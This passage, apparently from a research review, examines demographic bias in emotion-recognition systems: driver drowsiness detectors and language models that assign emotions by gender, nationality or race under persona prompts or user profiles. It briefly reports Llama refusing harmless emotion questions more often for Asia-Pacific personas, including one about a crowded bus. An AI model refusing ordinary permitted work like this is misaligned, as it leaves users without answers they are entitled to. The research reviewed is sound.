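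*Who does drowsiness detection protect?* (27 November 2026), from the EU-funded research project ALFIE, describes a test of six models on about 2,000 images, half of them showing drowsy drivers. Five models were publicly available, and the sixth was built by Catalink, the company that ran the audit. The auditors tested each model on the full camera image and on the face alone, for 12 configurations in total. Five people labelled each driver's apparent ethnicity and gender, and noted glasses and facial hair.

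In every configuration, F1 differed by 27 to 42 points between the ethnic groups with the best and worst results. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the groups with the worst results. Gender differences were smaller, but men had significantly better results than women in 7 of the 12 configurations. One model missed 31% of drowsy women and 15% of drowsy men, a difference that its overall accuracy did not show. Unlike many audits of emotion recognition, this audit tested every gap for statistical significance.

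Glasses, which cover the eyes, made detection worse in 9 configurations. Beards made it better in 9, even though a beard doesn't make closed eyes easier to see. The auditors suspect that the models learned a shortcut. For example, if bearded men appeared more often among the drowsy drivers in the training images, the models would treat a beard as evidence of drowsiness. Grzelak and Brandao, who audited an earlier drowsiness detector, also named facial hair as a source of error, along with skin tone and objects that cover the face.

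The two models that the auditors ranked highest for average fairness were close to guessing at random. That explains their small gaps between groups, and it may also explain Ultravox's.

### Would balanced data solve the problem?

Many engineers would respond to these results by balancing the data. Whether that works depends on what they balance.

AffectNet and FER+ already have equal numbers of men and women overall, but this is not enough. Equal numbers within each emotion help much more, because a model then can't use gender to predict the label. In Dominguez-Catena and colleagues' experiments, the large gaps appeared when the researchers moved away from that balance. But balancing AffectNet this way meant discarding about 44% of its angry faces. Balancing it by age and race as well would be far harder, because the dataset may contain only a handful of angry Black women over 70.

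Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, found significant demographic bias in all four common datasets they examined, including AffectNet, with the greatest bias in race. After testing seven models, they concluded that high accuracy does not guarantee fairness and that developers have to address bias in the data and the model together.

Balancing the number of faces from each group also does not correct biased labels. Suppose observers call a man angry when he frowns slightly, but a woman only when she scowls. A dataset with 1,000 "angry" faces of each gender would then include slight frowns from the men but only scowls from the women. A model trained on it could learn to require a stronger expression before labelling a woman angry.

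Better training data might still help the Middle Eastern drivers in the drowsiness audit, so the audit is weak evidence against balancing. ALFIE's article argues that their poor results were not simply due to too few examples, because they were one of the largest groups. But they were a large group in the test images, which makes the measurement more reliable without showing how many Middle Eastern drivers were in the training data.

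Developers can balance a dataset only on characteristics that somebody recorded. Depression and schizophrenia can flatten a person's expressions without always dulling their feelings, and Parkinson's disease alters the rhythm and melody of speech. Most of the papers that Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga reviewed did not mention their participants' health, and a few stated that everyone was healthy. A dataset balanced by age, gender and race could still include nobody whose face shows less emotion than they feel.

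## Do language models attribute emotions by stereotype?

Language models learn from text that contains people's stereotypes, so a model that knows someone's gender or nationality may apply a stereotype when inferring their emotions. This can happen even though a written description has no wrinkles or pitch for software to misread. Models usually apply such stereotypes when researchers ask them to play a person from a given group. The evidence is much weaker when nobody asks for role-play.

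Researchers study this question through emotion attribution, the task of naming the emotion a given person would feel in a described event. The standard test keeps the event fixed and changes only the persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as, or about, a person with stated attributes. For example, a model might read about an argument with a close friend and answer "anger" as a man but "sadness" as a woman. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the persona must have caused the change. The flip rate is the share of answers that change when only the persona changes.

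If a model's answer changes when the profile changes, the profile affects the answer, but this doesn't show which answer is wrong. To determine that, researchers need events for which someone has reported the emotion.

### A survey with seven emotions per person

Most of these tests take their events from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), which the psychologists Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott directed in the 1990s. According to the University of Geneva's *Research Material and Online research*, students around the world reported situations in which they had felt each of seven emotions: joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal* (Scherer, 1997) reports a total of 2,921 respondents in 37 countries. The AI tests use a smaller version with 7,665 events, which would come from about 1,095 people at seven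 events each.

ISEAR asked each participant for one event per emotion, so about a seventh of the events are anger events for both sexes. A man who loses his temper every day and a woman who does so once a year each supply one. The dataset therefore can't show how often men and women get angry. It can show whether a model assigns the wrong emotion to an event that made somebody angry. Its labels are also self-reports, which most face datasets lack.

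Each label describes only one person's emotion, though, so if an argument made a woman angry, the survey doesn't show what a man would have felt in her place.

### Anger for men, sadness for women

*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) was the founding study. The researchers gave 7,586 ISEAR events to five models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Mistral-7b and OpenAI's GPT-4. Each model answered as a man and as a woman, with three wordings of the persona prompt. After discarding answers longer than one word, the researchers had 212,936 left.

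The models attributed anger to men 13,173 times and to women 7,042 times, and sadness to men 6,886 times and to women 10,635 times. They attributed pride to men more than twice as often as to women, and joy to women about 50% more often than to men. The higher counts of anger and pride for men match the human stereotype of men. The models used some words for only one gender, such as "hysteria" and "helpless" for women and "bravado" and "stoicism" for men.

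The size of the gap varied a great deal between models:

| Model | "Anger" as a man | "Anger" as a woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 2,812 | 2,034 | 1.4 |
| Llama2-13b | 2,375 | 877 | 2.7 |
| Llama2-70b | 3,270 | 645 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7b | 3,109 | 2,608 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 1,607 | 878 | 1.8 |

Within the Llama 2 family, the gap widened as the models got larger. All five models showed the same gender pattern for anger, sadness, pride and joy, but not for shame and guilt. For example, the smallest Llama 2 model attributed shame more often to women, while the largest attributed it more often to men.

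The researchers restricted Llama2-13b to the seven ISEAR emotions so they could check its answers against what respondents had reported. They measured precision as well as recall. Precision for anger is the share of the model's "anger" answers that are correct.

| Persona and emotion | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Man, anger | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Woman, anger | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Man, sadness | 0.85 | 0.88 |
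| Woman, sadness | 0.46 | 0.98 |

For every 100 anger events, the model correctly identifies 93 when it answers as a man, but it also labels about 89 other events "anger". When it answers as a woman, it identifies only 49 and mislabels about 11 other events as anger. It therefore attributes too much anger to men and too little to women. It also attributes too much sadness to women.

One event was a serious argument with someone dear to the respondent, a woman who had felt angry. Llama2-7b answered "sadness" when told to play a woman, and wrote about loss and distance in the relationship. When told to play a man, it answered "anger" and wrote about a natural instinct to defend himself.

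Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes rather than men's and women's lived experience. Their evidence doesn't fully establish this, because the ISEAR survey balances the emotions artificially. If men were angry more often in daily life, a model that accurately reflected this difference would also over-predict their anger in ISEAR. But the real difference would have to be very large to justify these results. When answering as a man, Llama2-13b chose "anger" about three times as often, relative to the number of anger events, as when answering as a woman. Studies that ask people how they feel from moment to moment have found small gender differences or none.

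### Shame for Asians, joy and fear for Africans

Nationality has similar effects. Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, had four small models respond to ISEAR events as people from 110 countries, 22 from each of the five United Nations regions. The models were Gemma2-9B, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini. When the event was a big fight with their parents, Gemma2-9B attributed anger to an American and sadness to a Zambian.

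Overall, the four models disproportionately attributed shame to personas from the Asia-Pacific region, and fear, joy and disappointment to African ones. They attributed more embarrassment and regret to Western Europeans, and more frustration and disgust to Eastern Europeans. The patterns varied by model. Gemma and GPT-4o mini both attributed more shame to Asia-Pacific personas and more joy to African ones, while Llama attributed more frustration to Latin Americans. When the researchers added a gender to each nationality, the models attributed more anger and shame to men, and more sadness and fear to women.

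The researchers also asked for explanations. One scenario was a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house. As a Chinese persona, Llama gave shame as the emotion, because the quarrel went against Confucian values of family unity. As an Indian persona, it gave frustration, and explained that heated discussions would be common in India because of cultural and family expectations. As an American persona, it gave anxiety about where the conversation might lead, and didn't mention national culture. A model's explanations don't reliably show how it reached its answers, but these would still present stereotypes to a user who read them.

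Llama also refused to answer about 6% of the questions for Asia-Pacific personas, compared with 3% to 4% for the other regions. When given a North Korean persona, it refused even to name an emotion for getting into a crowded bus.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues then compared the models' answers with those of ISEAR respondents from 16 countries, again with a choice of seven emotions. These are the shares of events, for six of the countries, in which the models named the emotion that the respondent had reported:

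| Country | Joy | Sadness | Anger | Shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 94% | 76% | 33% | 21% |
| United States | 95% | 87% | 65% | 20% |
| China | 93% | 75% | 36% | 34% |
| India | 97% | 93% | 55% | 50% |
| Brazil | 94% | 88% | 56% | 55% |
| Malawi | 97% | 89% | 66% | 65% |

Joy is easy for the models to recognise, perhaps because it is the only pleasant emotion on the list. Anger and shame are much harder, and the results vary widely by country. The models recognised about a third of Chinese respondents' shame, well below their result for Brazil or Malawi. This suggests that they did not give Asian personas more shame because they understood Asian respondents well.

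These percentages measure recall, so a model could score 100% on shame by answering "shame" every time. Respondents in each country also described their own events, so the Swedish anger stories may have been harder to interpret than the Malawian ones.

The ISEAR data give a reason to doubt that nationality should matter much. *Evidence for universality in phenomenological emotion response system coherence* (Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopman, 2007) reanalysed the respondents' ratings of how they had experienced and expressed their emotions, and found that the vast majority of the variation was between individuals in the same country. The ratings don't cover which emotion an event provokes, but they suggest that knowing someone is Chinese or Indian reveals little about their emotional life.

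### A persona who reads other people's emotions

A model can also be asked to take on a persona and identify the emotion in a situation. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word itself. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, then read each scenario and completed a sentence such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". With no persona, it chose the intended word 15.2% of the time. When the researchers grouped the words into six families, such as anger and sadness, it chose the right family 87.1% of the time.

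When asked to answer as a physically disabled person, Llama labelled 26.5% of all the emotions "frustration". The scenarios covered 135 emotion words equally, so frustration was the intended answer in less than 1% of them. Some of the excess may come from a general tendency to fall back on familiar words when there are so many to choose from, but the words Llama favoured changed with the persona. As an Asian person, it often labelled anger, fear and sadness "shame", and as a Hindu it often answered "guilt". It was less accurate when answering as a woman, a Black person or someone with a low income or little education, and least accurate as a Black woman with a low income.

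When given a disabled persona, Llama identifies frustration across the scenarios. The persona is identifying the emotion in the scenario, which it may not feel itself, so the stereotype is about how disabled people view the world. A chatbot that knows its user is disabled might also attribute frustration to that user, but this experiment did not test that.

Okawa and colleagues also gave one scenario for each word to 60 people, nearly all in the United States, who sorted the scenarios into the six families. Black participants were more likely than others to read fear as anger, and so was Llama with a Black persona. Women tended to read anger as fear, as did Llama with a female persona. Both tendencies were stronger in the people than in the model.

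This is a useful warning against treating every difference between personas as an invention of the model. The study is small, though, with 16 Black participants and 28 women. A "misreading" means only that someone disagreed with the emotion specified in GPT-4o's instructions, so a Black participant who saw anger in a "fear" scenario may have had good reason to. Okawa and colleagues' comparison covers gender, race and education, so it doesn't support the result about disability.

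### When the persona is the user

A chatbot with user memory knows facts about the person it is talking to but doesn't have to pretend to be that person. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) came closer to this situation in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*. They gave four models 300 ISEAR events as if a user had written them, along with the user's age, gender and culture. There were 315 profiles, some with attributes left blank. The models had to name the user's emotion, with any giveaway emotion words hidden, and separately write a reply.

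Gender barely affected the anger the models inferred. Malik and colleagues converted each answer into intensities between 0 and 1. With age and culture also in the profile, telling Llama 3 70B that the user was male raised inferred anger by 0.003, and telling it that the user was female lowered it by 0.006. When gender was the only fact in the profile, the effects reversed direction. Effects this small would rarely matter to a user, although the researchers call the change marked. Culture had a larger effect. For users from "Confucian" cultures, a category in the World Values Survey's cultural map, inferred anger fell by about 0.04, a reduction that the researchers' data on real people did not support.

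The replies contained more obvious stereotypes. Llama was more likely to use "filial" and "piety" when replying to users from Confucian cultures, and "modesty" when replying to users from African-Islamic cultures. Replies to men used "dude", while replies to women used "gosh". A model could therefore infer the same emotion for two users and still talk to them as members of different groups.

Adding facts to a profile sometimes weakened the effect of each one. Software scored the replies from 0 to 2 on how well they explored feelings that the user had not mentioned. An age of 55 or older lowered Llama's score by 0.67 when it was the only fact in the profile, but by only 0.003 when the profile also included gender and culture. Tests that change one attribute in an otherwise empty profile may therefore overstate its effect in a fuller one.

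### Race and the news

Newer models still respond differently depending on race. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (October 2026), AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. The models reacted to 600 news headlines, half true and half false, while playing one of 12 personas, who were Black, white or Asian, male or female, and 25 or 60 years old. They rated each persona's reaction on six scales, such as happy to unhappy and calm to angry. They saw every headline both with and without a label stating whether it was true.

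The researchers compared Black and white personas separately for each model, scale and type of headline. In 82 of the 84 comparisons with a statistically significant difference, the model attributed more negative feelings to the Black personas. Both exceptions came from Claude after it was told that a headline was false. On four of the six scales, Claude's ratings in this condition almost never depended on the persona.

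The odds of a more positive rating were typically about 40% lower for a Black persona than for a white one (an odds ratio of about 0.6). For example, if a white persona had a 50% chance of a rating above "unhappy", a Black persona would have a chance of about 38%. Some of the largest gaps were for anger, the emotion that face-reading services also over-attributed to Black basketball players. Asian and female personas also tended to receive more negative ratings, but less consistently. The effect of age depended on the model.

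Language models portrayed Black readers as more upset even by headlines that were not about race, immigration or policing. AlDahoul and colleagues had two people identify every headline on those subjects, which might give a model good reason to do so. Only 42 of the 600 headlines qualified, and the gap was just as large for the rest, with a typical odds ratio of 0.59, compared with 0.61 for those 42. This suggests a general association between Black people and negative feelings rather than a reaction to particular news.

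The study did not compare the models' ratings with those of real Black and white readers, so it can't be used to tell how wrong the models were. Differences in experience seem unlikely to make Black readers unhappier about headlines on every subject, but this is a judgement of plausibility rather than a finding. The researchers propose equal ratings as a design target and don't claim that Black and white readers feel the same.

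### Does a persona prompt ask for a stereotype?

One objection to the role-play studies is that their instructions invite stereotyped answers. In one of their prompts, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tell the model that it is critical to stay true to "the characteristics and attributes of this role". When the role is only "a man", the model has nothing but generalisations about men to work with. A human actor given the same instructions might well play an angry man too.

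This objection explains why the models produce stereotypes, but it does not make their portrayals accurate. A faithful portrayal of the men in ISEAR would name the emotions those men reported. When Llama2-13b played a man, it named anger for nearly twice as many events as it should have. Companies and researchers also use personas to simulate survey respondents and audiences, and for that purpose a caricature is a failure even if the prompt encouraged it.

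The objection is much stronger against applying these results to ordinary emotion recognition, where nobody asks the model to adopt a persona. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested that case with 1,000 written descriptions of photographs, changing only the gender of the person described, for example by replacing "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she". Six models then chose from 26 emotions to describe how the person felt.

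GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant gender difference for any emotion. GPT-4o mini and Mistral each showed one, and Llama 3.3 showed two. None of these four differences involved anger or sadness. Herbert and colleagues interpret the four as bias, but they ran 155 significance tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight would be significant by chance if the tests were independent and there were no bias.

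This is the best evidence here that the stereotype depends on role-play, but the test could easily have missed a stereotype. It compared the total number of times a model chose each emotion for men and for women. If swapping the gender added anger to one description and removed it from another, the totals would not change. The photographs also showed few angry people. When the researchers removed gender from the descriptions, two retrained versions of Mistral found anger in about 2% of them and engagement in over 90%. In ISEAR, a seventh of the events made someone angry, so a bias about anger has many more chances to appear there.

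Stereotypes can also appear when a model writes freely. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) examined stories written by models that handle both images and text. Most of the models used more emotion words for female characters than for male ones. This is more like the belief that women are the more emotional sex than like a misreading of any particular woman.

The role-play results also call for caution because a one-word answer can magnify a small difference. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues set the models to always give their most probable answer. Suppose a model gives a man in some situation a 41% chance of anger and a 40% chance of sadness, and a woman the reverse. It will answer "anger" for every man in that situation and "sadness" for every woman, although its estimates differ by only one percentage point. The count of 13,173 to 7,042 therefore doesn't measure how strongly the models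 associate anger with men. An app that displays only the most likely emotion would magnify the difference in the same way.

Most of the models in these studies are also small or old. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are among the newest, but both are cheaper models, and their makers' leading models may do better or worse. In the Llama 2 family, the largest model had the widest gender gap.

Finally, the persona tests all state the group explicitly, while real users often reveal it indirectly. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that models can infer a persona from cues in a conversation. Maria's name suggests that she is a woman, and her choice of words may suggest where she grew up. A model could use these cues to stereotype her even if her stored profile were empty, leaving her no entry to correct or delete.

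## Does telling a language model who the user is make its reading more accurate?

Researchers test whether a profile makes a model more accurate by having it answer with and without the profile and comparing both sets of answers with labels they treat as correct. Age, gender and nationality rarely help consistently and often make the answers worse. A record of what the person previously wrote and felt seems to help a little, though fewer researchers have tested this.

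### How accurate models are without a profile

A profile has little to add if a model already reads emotions almost perfectly. How close models are to that depends heavily on the test. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave nine models a new set of 480 items written by experts, in English and Chinese. These are the scores of five of them:

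| Model | Average, English | Average, Chinese | Hidden emotions, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 64.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 63.0% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 55.9% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 47.1% | 24.2% |

The averages cover five tasks, including predicting emotions and judging how serious a crisis is. Hidden emotions, which people feel but hold back, were especially hard for the models. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the colleague's restrained resistance "grievance", which implies hurt, but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction.

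Models that read emotions accurately did not always converse well. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in Chinese but came last of the nine when Lv and colleagues compared the models' conversations in pairs. All nine date from 2025, so today's leading models may well do better.

Models score much higher on older tests designed for people. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 91% of the questions on the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, a multiple-choice test from 2008. It also cites research in which models beat people on such tests by over 40%. The scenarios are short, each has one intended answer, and the models may have seen some of them in training. On this test, a profile could lower the best models' scores more than it could raise them.

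### Every combination of attributes

Sociodemographic prompting means telling a model which groups a person belongs to and asking how that person would judge a text. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* is the most systematic test of it that includes emotion. In it, Kamruzzaman and colleagues gave five small open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) every possible combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets. Four tasks were to rate a text's toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness. The fifth was emotion attribution with ISEAR, the survey in which each respondent described one event for each of seven emotions.

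ISEAR recorded seven attributes, which can be combined in 127 ways. The researchers worded each prompt in three ways and averaged the results. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Attributes in the prompt | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-R1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 60.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 35.7% |
| Age | 68.7% | 64.1% | 55.5% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
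| Gender | 65.4% | 61.1% | 53.5% | 60.7% | 31.7% |
| Country | 47.4% | 62.5% | 42.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% |
| Father's occupation | 46.3% | 59.1% | 45.7% | 59.1% | 29.9% |
| Field of study | 41.8% | 60.8% | 47.2% | 58.2% | 31.0% |
| All seven | 62.6% | 62.3% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 30.1% |

Including the user's age in the prompt raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 points and Qwen's by 3.8. Every demographic prompt lowered accuracy for Gemma, the most accurate of the five models, and DeepSeek, the least accurate. Llama gained at most about one point, when the prompt included age, gender and both parents' occupations. That was the best of 127 combinations tested on the same events, so some of the gain may be luck.

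Mistral's large improvement probably didn't come from information about age. About 79% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, so the age given in the prompt was nearly the same most of the time. Adding the father's occupation raised accuracy by 10.8 points, but a father's job seems unlikely to reveal so much about his child's feelings. A more likely cause is the wording of the prompt. Mistral was instructed to rate the emotion of a text when there was no profile, but to predict how a person would rate it when there was one, which may have shifted its focus to the person in the story. A prompt that mentioned a person without describing them would test this explanation.

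ISEAR has equal numbers of each emotion, which also limits what a profile can contribute, because a respondent's country alone can't make one emotion more likely than another. Country could help only by changing what the described event means, for example if failing an exam is a greater disgrace in some countries than in others. Gemma's 31-point drop when given the field of study therefore looks more like distraction than a reasonable use of that fact.

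No model did best on any task when given all the attributes. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that accuracy peaks at one to three well-chosen attributes and then declines. Their emotion results fit this only loosely, because Gemma did much better with all seven attributes than with field of study alone. The choice of attributes seems to have mattered at least as much as the number.

Results on the other tasks were also mixed. For toxicity, four of the five models scored higher with a short profile. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human ratings and 1 is perfect agreement, Mistral rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's sexual orientation and political affiliation. For politeness, four of the five did best with no profile, and adding the rater's race lowered DeepSeek's score from 0.244 to 0.101. The researchers write that DeepSeek did best without demographics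 on every task, but in their sentiment results it scored 0.291 with one five-attribute combination and 0.265 with no profile. That difference may be due to chance, since the task had 511 combinations.

### Why an informative attribute may not help

Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no significant correlation, for any of the five models on any of the five tasks, between how strongly an attribute shapes people's answers and how well it works in a prompt. Their explanation is "directional coherence", which means that the groups within an attribute treat the same words as evidence for the same answer. To measure it, they trained a simple classifier that could weight each word differently for each group, then compared the weights. Age would be coherent for the word "idiot" if older and younger readers both took it as a sign that a comment is offensive, even if older readers took it more seriously.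 Gender would be incoherent for "stubborn" if men tended to read it as praise and women as criticism. In the sentiment dataset, the correlation between men's and women's word weights was −0.63, so words that pushed the prediction one way for men tended to push it the other way for women.

A classifier trained on thousands of ratings can learn both patterns, but a prompted model is given only the word "woman" and must already have learned how women's readings differ from men's. Orlikowski and colleagues likewise found that training on relevant examples brought models closer to people's judgments than prompting did.

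Persona prompts may fail because models change their answers in ways that have little to do with the group named. Experiments by Occhipinti and colleagues support this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but a Black profile raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow users' requests) by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators found emails slightly less polite than average, but an Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite. Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue instead that no single persona prompt can satisfy groups with opposed patterns, which is not quite convincing because each prompt names only one of the groups.

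Instruction tuning may be part of the cause. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 "base" models, which have only learned to continue text, but only 5 of the 12 instruction-tuned ones. Chatbots are instruction-tuned, so the less encouraging result applies to most users.

Directional coherence does not explain the emotion results. Country and field of study were both more coherent than age in ISEAR, but they reduced Gemma's accuracy far more. Kamruzzaman and colleagues acknowledge this. They also had only five attributes to compare on two of the tasks, so the idea is best treated as a hypothesis.

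Larger models had already given inconsistent results. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) asked nine models, including GPT-4, questions such as how offensive a white person would find a text. Specifying the group helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black participants would find a comment, but made no difference to GPT-4's predictions. When the models predicted politeness ratings, specifying the group increased both models' errors for Black participants.

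The best argument for sociodemographic prompting is that, even without a profile, a model's ratings match some groups better than others. In Sun and colleagues' study, the models' ratings without a profile were closer to those of white participants than to those of Black or Asian participants. Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, whose ratings were also closest to those of annotators with a college degree. However, adding a profile doesn't reliably correct this imbalance.

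### How user memory affects an emotion test

Sociodemographic prompts describe the person whose judgment the model has to predict, while user memory describes the person typing, who may be asking about somebody else. Fang and colleagues tested how user memory affects answers about other people, using 15 models and the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he is getting a promotion, and the model has to choose whether he is most likely to feel pride, relief, joy (the correct answer), hope or guilt.

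The model received a profile of its user before each question. The researchers took 30 personas and wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each. One pair is a history professor with an endowed chair and a Georgian townhouse, and a part-time lecturer at three colleges who sells blood plasma to pay for library loans. The questions are about someone other than the user, so the profile should make no difference. The researchers removed nine of the 42 questions because too many annotators thought that people from different backgrounds might answer them differently.

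These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
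| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Both kinds of profile significantly changed accuracy for 11 of the 15 models. Ten became less accurate, while GPT-OSS 20B improved by about six points. Qwen2.5 7B got significantly worse only for advantaged users, and three other small models showed no significant change.

The flip rate, the share of answers that changed when a profile was added, was higher for disadvantaged profiles than for advantaged ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 10.8 points for advantaged users and 13.5 points for disadvantaged ones, so it must have changed at least that share of its answers in each case.

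For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, accuracy differed by 2.7 points between advantaged and disadvantaged users, which is less than one question out of 33 and much smaller than the effect of having a profile at all. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, the difference was about five points, which is more than they lost when given an advantaged profile. Six models, including most of the strongest, were significantly more accurate for advantaged users. The largest gap, almost seven points, was in Qwen2.5 7B, which was more accurate for disadvantaged users. Fang and colleagues conclude that memory favours privileged users, but this seems to be a tendency among some capable models rather than a rule. When they varied income, education or disability separately in three models, they found no significant differences, so it is unclear which facts in the longer profiles caused the gaps.

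### Age, gender, religion and race

Fang and colleagues also built 81 shorter profiles by combining three age groups, three genders, three religious categories and three races. No group got less accurate readings from every model. Mistral Large 2 was 6.1 points less accurate when told its user was Muslim than when told its user was Christian. Qwen3 4B was about three points less accurate for non-binary users than for men, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.8 points more accurate for non-binary users. A small DeepSeek model was less accurate for users over 65, while Mistral Large 2 was more accurate for them than for middle-aged users.

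In a further test, the user asked the model for advice about their own problem, and the researchers scored the advice against experts' rankings of the possible responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, gave significantly worse advice to women and non-binary users than to men. Qwen3 4B, with its reasoning mode on, gave better advice to non-binary users than to men.

These demographic results need caution because the paper is inconsistent. The comparison group is Christian in the method description but non-religious in the main chart. According to the text, Qwen3 4B did much better for Muslim and non-binary users on the emotion test, but in the detailed results its scores for both groups are significantly lower in at least one of its modes.

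### How much the memory experiment shows

The test has only 33 questions, so each is worth three percentage points. The significance tests probably reflect how much scores varied between profiles, and a different set of questions might have produced different gaps. An appendix gives another set of scores, apparently for all 42 questions, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls from 81.0% to 73.4% and 69.9%. The drop is smaller, but the order is the same. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant facts.

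Some of the drop could come from distraction. When Fang and colleagues put an unrelated conversation before the question, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 69% to 44%. Adding a user profile lowered it by only one or two points. But distraction can't explain all of the drop, because GPT-OSS 20B did worse after unrelated text and better with a profile.

The researchers also examined the models' written reasoning. They had two other AI models sort the errors by type and asked people to settle disagreements. DeepSeek-R1 used facts from the profile in 93% of its errors for advantaged users and 71% of its errors for disadvantaged users. GPT-OSS 20B did so in 4% or less, so it seems to have mostly ignored the profile.

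The larger limit is that the profiles were irrelevant by design. The researchers removed questions whose answers might depend on them. The experiment shows that irrelevant facts can distort a model's answers, which matters because a chatbot's memory is full of facts unrelated to the current question. But relevant facts may still help. If Maria writes that her nephew forgot her birthday, a note that he is her only living relative would help a model understand how much it hurt.

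*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes the same problem outside emotion recognition. Irrelevant memories interfered with assistants' understanding of what users wanted. A method that selectively used memories fixed 80% of the bad cases observed in a large commercial assistant.

### Does a person's own history help?

To test whether relevant facts help, researchers need people's reports of their own feelings over time. A 2026 competition used such data from American service-industry workers, who wrote about how they felt and rated how pleasant the feeling was (0 to 4) and how energised they were (0 to 2). The training data contained 2,764 entries from 137 people.

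In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS 120B either 15 earlier entries by the same person, with that person's ratings, or 15 entries by other people. The average error for pleasantness was 0.59 points with the person's own entries and 0.69 with other people's. It fell from 0.66 with ten of the person's own entries to 0.57 with twenty. The person's own entries did not reduce the error for energy.

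Hryhoryeva and colleagues call the benefit small. The correlation between predicted and reported pleasantness barely changed, at 0.65 with the person's own entries and 0.63 to 0.66 with other people's, depending on how the researchers chose the examples. A smaller error with a similar correlation suggests that the model learned mainly where each person's ratings usually fall, not how to interpret that person's words. This would be hard to reproduce in a chatbot, because its users seldom rate their feelings.

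The team also tried to forecast how each person's feelings would change by the next entry. Their best models used only recent ratings and a learned representation of the user, not the text.

Phone records can also provide a history of the user. In *PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026), a language model searched the phone records of 50 cancer survivors, compared each person's current behaviour with their usual pattern, and retrieved similar past cases. It had to predict whether the person wanted to change how they were feeling. Its balanced accuracy (50% is chance) was 65% with this evidence alone and 74% when it also had the diary entry the person had just written.

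This is encouraging for systems that use an individual baseline, but it doesn't show how much the baseline contributed, because Wang and colleagues compared the system with a simpler one that differed both in how it worked and in how much history it had access to. The comparison with the diary is the clearest, and it shows the value of asking people how they feel now.

A user's history can also help a model choose what to say, which is a different skill from recognising an emotion. *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) introduces a large dataset for this purpose built from long-term conversations between users and AI, and evaluates each reply using criteria based on that user's personality and past. A reply could score well for suiting the user's personality even if the model had misjudged their current mood.

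All of this assumes that the assistant has stored the history correctly. *MemEmo* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested five memory systems, the software that controls what a chatbot saves and retrieves. The systems had to extract emotional information from conversations, update it, answer questions about it and detect conflicts in it. None scored above 45% overall.

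## What would make emotion inference fair?

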